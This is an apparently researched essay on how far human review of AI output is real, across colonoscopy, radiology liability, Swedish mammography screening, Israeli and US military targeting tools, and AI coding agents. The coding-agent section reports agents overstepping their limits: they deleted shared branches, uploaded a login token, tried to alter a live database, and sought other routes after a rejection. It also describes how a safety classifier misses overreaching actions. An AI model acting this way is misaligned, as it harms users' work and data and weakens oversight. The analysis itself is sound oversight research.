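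The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

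But this was an observational study in which nobody randomly chose which doctors would start using AI, so anything else that changed at the clinics between autumn and winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

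The patients changed as well. The median age of those examined without AI in the later period was 59, down from 62, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The detection rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and in 37% of cases they didn't know why the patient needed a colonoscopy.

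Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean. If a clinic has an unusually good three months, its next three months will probably be worse whatever it does. The clinic with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. A comparison with similar clinics that had not introduced AI would have helped, because a fall there over the same months would have suggested a cause other than AI.

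Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the effects of time, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a few months with AI erased skills built up over decades. They also suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it, which is more plausible. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI support. Doctors who now search less carefully could presumably recover more easily than doctors who have lost the skill.

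In the later period, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%. This was higher than the rate without AI at the time, but no higher than the doctors had achieved before the tool was introduced. The study can't establish why the rate without AI fell. If AI caused the fall, the tool was only partly making up for a loss it had created, but if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the tool was helping. Reassuringly, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI hardly changed, although these were rare in both periods.

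### How jurors judge a missed finding

A doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and judged the radiologist as jurors would. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers deliberately recruited ordinary people instead of radiologists.

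The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version of the case. One version involved no AI. In the others, an AI had examined the same scan and either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for this error if the AI had detected the abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that makes AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist in that situation.

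Suppose an AI flags a spot on a scan, and the radiologist thinks it is a harmless shadow. If she reports it anyway and it turns out to be nothing, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up scan and probably nobody sues. If she dismisses it and it turns out to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the AI flagged it and she overruled the AI. Her safest choice is therefore to report the spot even when she is fairly sure it is harmless. She still has the formal authority to disagree with the AI, but the legal risk of doing so falls mostly on her.

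The pressure is weaker when the AI finds nothing, because a radiologist who reports something the AI missed has no obvious reason to fear a lawsuit. But a radiologist who is unsure and says nothing can later point out that the AI missed it too. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. The experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' behavior, so the effect on medical decisions is an inference, though a plausible one.

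Jurors who were told the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. This makes sense, because a jury hears about the one scan where the AI was right but not about the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed that week. A hospital that wants its radiologists to judge scans independently could start by recording those false alarms.

The order of work also affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Jurors were less inclined to hold her liable when she had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when she had read it only afterward. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict real verdicts, and that reading twice might not protect a radiologist if the AI had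 also missed the bleed.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result is much like judging first in the heart-sound experiment, where it did not make participants more accurate. It may work better for scans, since the tasks are different. But hospitals now have a legal reason to adopt it whether or not it helps patients.

### How Swedish breast screening divided the work

In most of these experiments, the AI offered a diagnosis, or something close to it, and the doctor decided whether to accept it. A large Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI for a different task and had much better results.

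European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of mammograms fell into each score.
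2. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score below 10, and two read each of those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. The software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. They could send difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

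The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. These come closer than anything in the insurance or welfare cases to an independent count of what the reviewers missed, although some grow so quickly that there may have been nothing to see. The final figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and the rest from the earlier report:

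| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (called back, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
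| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the final results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which slightly overstates them. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the result met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the reduction as non-significant, but still supports AI-assisted reading.

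The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but although AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. It is encouraging that most of them were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Only data on deaths could show whether finding these cancers early saves lives.

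In MASAI, the AI mainly decided how much human attention each mammogram received. It gave each one a score, such as 3, rather than a diagnosis for a radiologist to sign. The radiologist was supposed to form a view before turning on the AI's marks. She still had to examine the image and decide whether to call the woman back, whereas a doctor signing PxDx denials only had to click. The time saved on mammograms that probably showed nothing made it possible to keep a second reader for those most likely to show cancer.

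The separation wasn't complete. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so a low score might have led them to look less carefully. They were also told to call back every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which comes close to asking them to approve the AI's decision. The trial compared the whole arrangement with double reading, so it can't show which part helped. Perhaps hiding the marks made no difference, and the benefit came mostly from the AI drawing attention to tumours that people tend to overlook.

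In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading outperformed conventional reading. Triple reading protects the radiologists' first judgement from the AI's influence better than MASAI did, but it doesn't reduce the number of initial readings they do, so a programme short of radiologists has less reason to adopt it.

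The setting of MASAI was also favourable. Of its 16 breast radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. The radiologists rolled a dice before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they regularly practised without AI. Radiologists in a clinic that used AI for every patient would not get that practice.

Budzyń and colleagues warn that if regular use of AI makes doctors less careful without it, trials comparing aided with unaided doctors will exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors are no longer at their best. They were writing about colonoscopy trials, but the problem could also affect MASAI, where the same radiologists read for both groups. There is no direct evidence that these radiologists' unaided reading got worse. Researchers could check this fairly simply by comparing the cancers the radiologists found by standard double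 reading during the trial with those they found in the years before it, allowing for changes in the women screened.

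## Military targets: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist examined every mammogram, whatever score the AI gave it. Israeli intelligence officers have described a much less thorough check on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for the air force to bomb. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

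Lavender and the American system Maven are decision-support systems that suggest targets and leave the decision to a person. Nobody can appeal a strike the way a patient can appeal an insurer's refusal.

### From a suggestion to a strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists six: find the target, fix its position and confirm what it is, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the result. A person has to intervene before the fifth step to prevent any harm.

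Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a war crimes researcher's comparison of the rival accounts, describes the Israeli version, partly from the work of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. Combined with the military's own statements, it looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What should happen | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | A tool or an analyst proposes a person or building | Discard it |
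| Examination | An analyst checks it against other intelligence | Reject it |
| Planning | Staff choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians will die | Change the weapon, warn residents or cancel |
| Review | Lawyers and senior intelligence officers study the proposal | Send it back |
| Approval | An officer weighs the expected deaths against the military advantage | Refuse |
| Strike | Someone confirms that the target is still there | Call it off |

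Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets a machine has proposed. But people may review a target less carefully at some stages than at others. Cox, a former military lawyer, says in a reply to Elliott that lawyers can't review every file in a large war, and that attacks in defence of troops don't require a formal estimate of civilian deaths.

Elliott and Cox also disagree about Fire Factory, an Israeli tool that Mimran and Dahan describe as merging target development with part of the planning. Elliott wants these jobs kept apart so that the people who carry out strikes don't also choose whom to strike. Cox answers that intelligence and operations staff have to work closely together, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. He is probably right that they need to work closely, but merging two stages can still remove a point at which somebody would have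 said no.

The Israeli military says the expected number of civilian deaths determined how senior the approving officer had to be. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas-led fighters were still in southern Israel, let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians.

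### What six officers said about Lavender

Abraham (2024) gave the first public account of Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets.

In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. The list had a few dozen names. After the attack of 7 October, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. It did not know who most of the junior members were, and it had too few analysts to investigate tens of thousands of people.

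Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

According to the full article, archived by the AI Incident Database, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of them. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat its output essentially as an order and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

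That sample was an audit, which neither Cigna nor the Polish job centres seem to have carried out. But the army used it to justify dropping the individual checks. A sample of 300 would have put the error rate at 10%, give or take three or four percentage points, which is precise enough. The bigger problem is that the figure applied only to the threshold score the army was using at the time. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. At times the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers, so the error rate had presumably risen.

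Lavender was also trained on a loose definition of a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained it said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A tool that learns from their phone habits will tend to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

### What 20 seconds could catch

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in less than three days. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 of the people listed would not have belonged to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two groups whose members Lavender was meant to identify.

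These figures are rough. The list peaked at 37,000 people, and the army did not necessarily bomb all of them. The 20 seconds was B.'s estimate of how long he himself took to confirm a person's identity. He said that permission to bomb also depended on examining the expected civilian harm, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole approval.

The check was brief, but the more serious problem was that it tested only whether the target was a man, which the officer could tell by listening to a voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a female target meant that Lavender had made a mistake. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the officer would notice the error, but if he had given it to his son, the officer would not. B. said that passing a phone to a son, a brother or another man was a common cause of mistakes. The check caught practically none of the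 men whom Lavender had wrongly marked, and listening for longer would not have changed that.

B. may not have been short of time, either. He said he did dozens of these checks a day, and fifty would have taken him 17 minutes. He surely had other duties, but time pressure excuses him less than it would a clerk with 400 claims to review. Another officer, who defended the practice, said more frankly that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, so the army would accept the errors and the resulting civilian deaths.

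The officers also had a strong incentive to approve targets. B. said that superiors shouted at them to bring more. The pressure apparently came from the top. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets.

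B. nevertheless thought the system had proved itself. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. His argument is serious, because a grieving officer with full discretion might well make more mistakes than Lavender did. But it supports using the scores to check an officer's judgement, and under the procedure he described, officers exercised almost none.

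Better identity checks would have prevented only some of the deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and officers said the army usually struck at night, when families were at home. People had set that policy, and closer supervision of Lavender would not have changed it, even if reviewers had correctly confirmed every name.

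### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under its directives and international law. It has called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it is a list of people the army may attack. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military gave a similar explanation of the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings as targets, in June 2024 and added that an authorised officer must approve each target.

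In a November 2023 statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, the Israeli military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Elliott observes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He suggests that both sides may be telling the truth, because the military may be describing how the process should work and the officers what happened in the first weeks of the war.

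That seems the most likely reading, but it remains a hypothesis. A rule requiring an independent examination isn't proof that anyone carried one out, and the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish what happened in every unit. Cox objects strongly to building a case on unnamed sources, whose knowledge and motives readers can't assess.

The public figures Elliott uses to test the official account are less decisive than he thinks. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and finds it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that rate. But ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each. That is a short time to decide whether a strike on a family home is lawful, but it is 50 times as long as B.'s check. The army had also probably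 approved some of the targets before the war.

The film *NAZA* (2026), which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, has since added testimony from 24 Israeli military insiders. Its title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In its most disputed claim, one insider says that the army approved a strike expected to kill as many as 500 civilians. *Israeli lawyer seeks Shin Bet probe into identities of soldiers* (David Israel, 2026) reports that the military calls the claim "completely false", says that people decide what to strike, and complains that nobody can independently verify who the witnesses are.

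The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so it can't be assumed that all 24 confirm the same allegation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most were intelligence officers, who produce early estimates and don't make the final decision. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had worked on final authorisations. The criticism somewhat weakens the claim about 500 deaths. It weakens the account of Lavender less, because intelligence officers were responsible for checking a suspect's identity, and if they didn't, the officer at the next stage received an unchecked name.

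Outsiders lack the records that could settle this. The 10% error rate comes from an internal check that nobody independent has audited. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied Israel's digital tools, partly using material that the military had apparently put online by mistake, but could not establish exactly what data Lavender used. Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate* notes that militaries rarely publish their pre-strike estimates of civilian deaths. The most useful figures would be simple, such as how many of Lavender's suggestions reviewers rejected at each stage and how long each analyst had the file open. An army could give these to an independent inspector without revealing its sources.

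### Maven and the first day in Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven to find objects in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Maven now combines image recognition with a platform that merges data from drones, satellites, radar and text, so staff can find and track targets on one screen.

Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* says the United States used AI to develop targets for its strikes on Iran in 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or about 42 an hour, slightly faster than Israel's 36 an hour at the start of the war in Gaza.

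Many people can review targets at once, and a military that plans an attack can prepare its list weeks or months ahead, which gives reviewers plenty of time. An average of one strike every 86 seconds therefore doesn't mean that somebody approved each target in 86 seconds. But the intelligence gets older while the list waits, so somebody has to check just before the strike that a building still matches its description in the file. On a day with 1,000 strikes, that last check is the one most likely to be done badly.

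### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, may be an example of nominal oversight. It is established that a strike hit the school, but the explanation that the attackers relied on outdated intelligence is less certain because it comes from sources. Even if that explanation is correct, it does not establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target, or whether anyone who approved the strike had the chance to see that the information was old.

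Former officials have said that people, not AI, were at fault. This is plausible if the intelligence was out of date, since people are responsible for keeping target files current, and a wrong entry would mislead staff with or without Maven. But the people at fault could be whoever failed to update the file, whoever approved the strike, or the commanders who set the pace. Blaming only the person who gave the final approval could make them a moral crumple zone, particularly if their screen showed a valid military target.

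Old intelligence also gets through a long chain of approvals more easily than other errors do. A file might still list a building as a barracks several years after it became a school. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander could each study the file carefully and approve the strike, but because all three would be relying on the same entry, their approvals would offer little more protection than one. The Pittsburgh screeners caught bad scores because they could look at records the tool had failed to load. The equivalent here would be a recent, dated image of the building that somebody must look at before approving the strike.

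### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not list what a person must see before making one.

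The directive is also mainly about weapons. Maven recommends targets and a person then orders the strike, possibly with an ordinary bomb, so the directive doesn't address much of what Maven does. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, and say that people will still make the final decisions.

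Whether an approval satisfies the standard depends on when judgement must be exercised. A commander could argue that he exercised it when he tested a tool, chose a threshold and decided what error rate to accept, and that later approvals merely apply his decision. Militaries have to work this way to some extent, because no general can study every target. Ben Daniel disagrees, arguing that when officers approve targets in seconds, we learn very little from a human signature on each strike about who is being killed or why.

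The Israeli army isn't bound by the American directive, but Lavender shows what the flexible reading could permit. By the officers' account, people decided once that being wrong about one man in ten was acceptable for junior targets, and nobody then had to judge whether a particular man had been wrongly identified. A standard that counts this as appropriate human judgement would allow almost any amount of rubber-stamping. The commanders' distinction between supporting and controlling has the same weakness, because it describes who holds the authority and not whether they use it.

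### Does AI make strikes more accurate?

The argument for these systems is that they can spare civilians. An analyst who can search all available intelligence in seconds might find that a family has moved into a building, or that two men share a name. Cox thinks one reasonable interpretation of the Israeli case is that the army used technology to choose targets better, which can reduce harm to bystanders. The Israeli military makes a similar claim.

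*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is one of the few attempts to compare this claim with a record of strikes. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. US forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The analysis reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. The headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), suggests that AI caused the increase.

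Other changes could explain the rise. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) says reported strikes then increased dramatically. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) counts 35 US strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, an increase officials attributed to more capable local partners. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without AI.

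So the analysis can't show that Maven caused the deaths. It weakens the claim that AI made the campaign more careful, but only somewhat, because Maven might have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. Even the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified.

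Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in deciding that the men inside were a threat. Without Maven, that decision might never have been made.

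This is close to Ben Daniel's main objection to the promise of precision. He argues that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, the army used them more freely, and unintended deaths increased. For example, if an army carries out 100 strikes with a 10% error rate, it hits 10 wrong targets. If a better system halves the error rate to 5% but the army now carries out 300 strikes, it hits 15.

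## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents may have to approve hundreds of actions a day, compared with the dozens of names a day checked by the officer who used Lavender. Programmers' mistakes usually lead to lost work or leaked data rather than deaths. Software can record every click, so there are better figures on these approvals than on military ones.

A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer to do multi-step software work. If a user asks it to fix a bug in a website, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, in which each user instruction led to about ten actions on average.

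Many of these actions are shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer, such as to delete a folder or send a file to another machine. A programmer can read the agent's code before using it, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. It may also leave no trace in the finished code, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

Claude Code originally stopped by default before running a command or changing a file and waited for the user to approve or reject the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, lists some mishaps from the company's internal log. Its agents had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the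 agent went further than the user intended while working on the user's task.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The March post put the figure at 93%. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time.

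Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their steps to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off entirely.

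People who face too many approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, or find a way to stop the prompts. Researchers and companies call this approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once"). In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

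The lack of information in command prompts probably explains part of the gap between plans and commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, while most command prompts consist of the raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where users learn least. A command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a user would have to open the script to know what she was approving.

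Users also know more about what they want than about how to do it. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. When users review a plan, they are judging something they have already thought about. They do this once, before work starts, when changing direction is easy. A prompt to approve a command interrupts the work, and rejecting the command may not stop the agent from pursuing the same end, since agents often look for another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

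These are good reasons to expect users to scrutinize plans more closely, but the two rejection rates don't measure scrutiny. A user may reject a safe plan because she would prefer a different design. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, a perfectly attentive user would reject them at the same rates.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they asked the same 203 developers who use coding agents about both reviewing code and approving actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The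 researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

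Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks each one. The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
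|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human prompts alongside the classifier would have added very little protection in this experiment. Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

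The testers had to answer every prompt. Someone who saw only a few unusual commands a week might examine each one properly and improve on the classifier alone, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who clicked through prompts quickly.

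Fatigue also can't be the main reason the testers did so badly. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or more breaks might have kept their catch rate near 17%, which is still very low. Most of them either didn't read the command, didn't understand it, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

### How far to trust the comparison

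Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent, which can work longer without supervision if nobody has to answer prompts. It says customers on business plans who use the classifier ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the study and published it in a product announcement. The announcement describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so readers can't judge whether a competent programmer should have recognised the danger.

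The testers also had less at stake than real users, because they weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. Some may have assumed that the researchers had made everything safe, while others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. On balance, the study probably understates how well people protect their own work, though nobody knows by how much. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

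The most important missing figure is how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but would be useless. The March post partly fills this gap. When Anthropic ran an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If that rate still holds, a user whose instructions each lead to ten actions would see a wrong block about once in 25 instructions. That seems tolerable, especially since the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

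Anthropic doesn't report a false rejection rate for the testers either, but they probably did somewhat better than guessing, since ordinary users reject only about 3% of prompts.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Using real work is an advantage over the experiment, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. The percentages also can't show which setting causes less harm overall, because the two kinds of session may be flagged at different rates.

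The March post is more cautious. Anthropic tested the earlier classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

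Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action, and that it was no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August experiment compared the classifier with typical reviewers, so its results don't contradict this. The 52 actions also can't show whether the classifier or human review is better, because some came from cases where an employee had caught the problem and refused permission.

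Both posts suggest that the classifier is much better than approving prompts without reading them, but may be worse than review by an expert who does read them. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most users probably think they review prompts carefully, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that many of them are careful only about code.

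### What people still decide

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have used the classifier by default, in a setting called auto mode. In October, the company announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since users can review and undo the edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions against what the user asked for.

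The user still chooses the task and can reject the plan. She can also tell the classifier which servers and accounts to trust, and add to the list of actions it should always block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting her for approval. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending the company's code or passwords to an outside site. To go ahead with one of these, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. When the work is finished, she can read the code before anyone uses it.

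A user can also interrupt the agent at any time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Still, it suggests that some people move from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. This only works if they actually watch, and an interruption can come too late to stop a command that deletes something in under a second.

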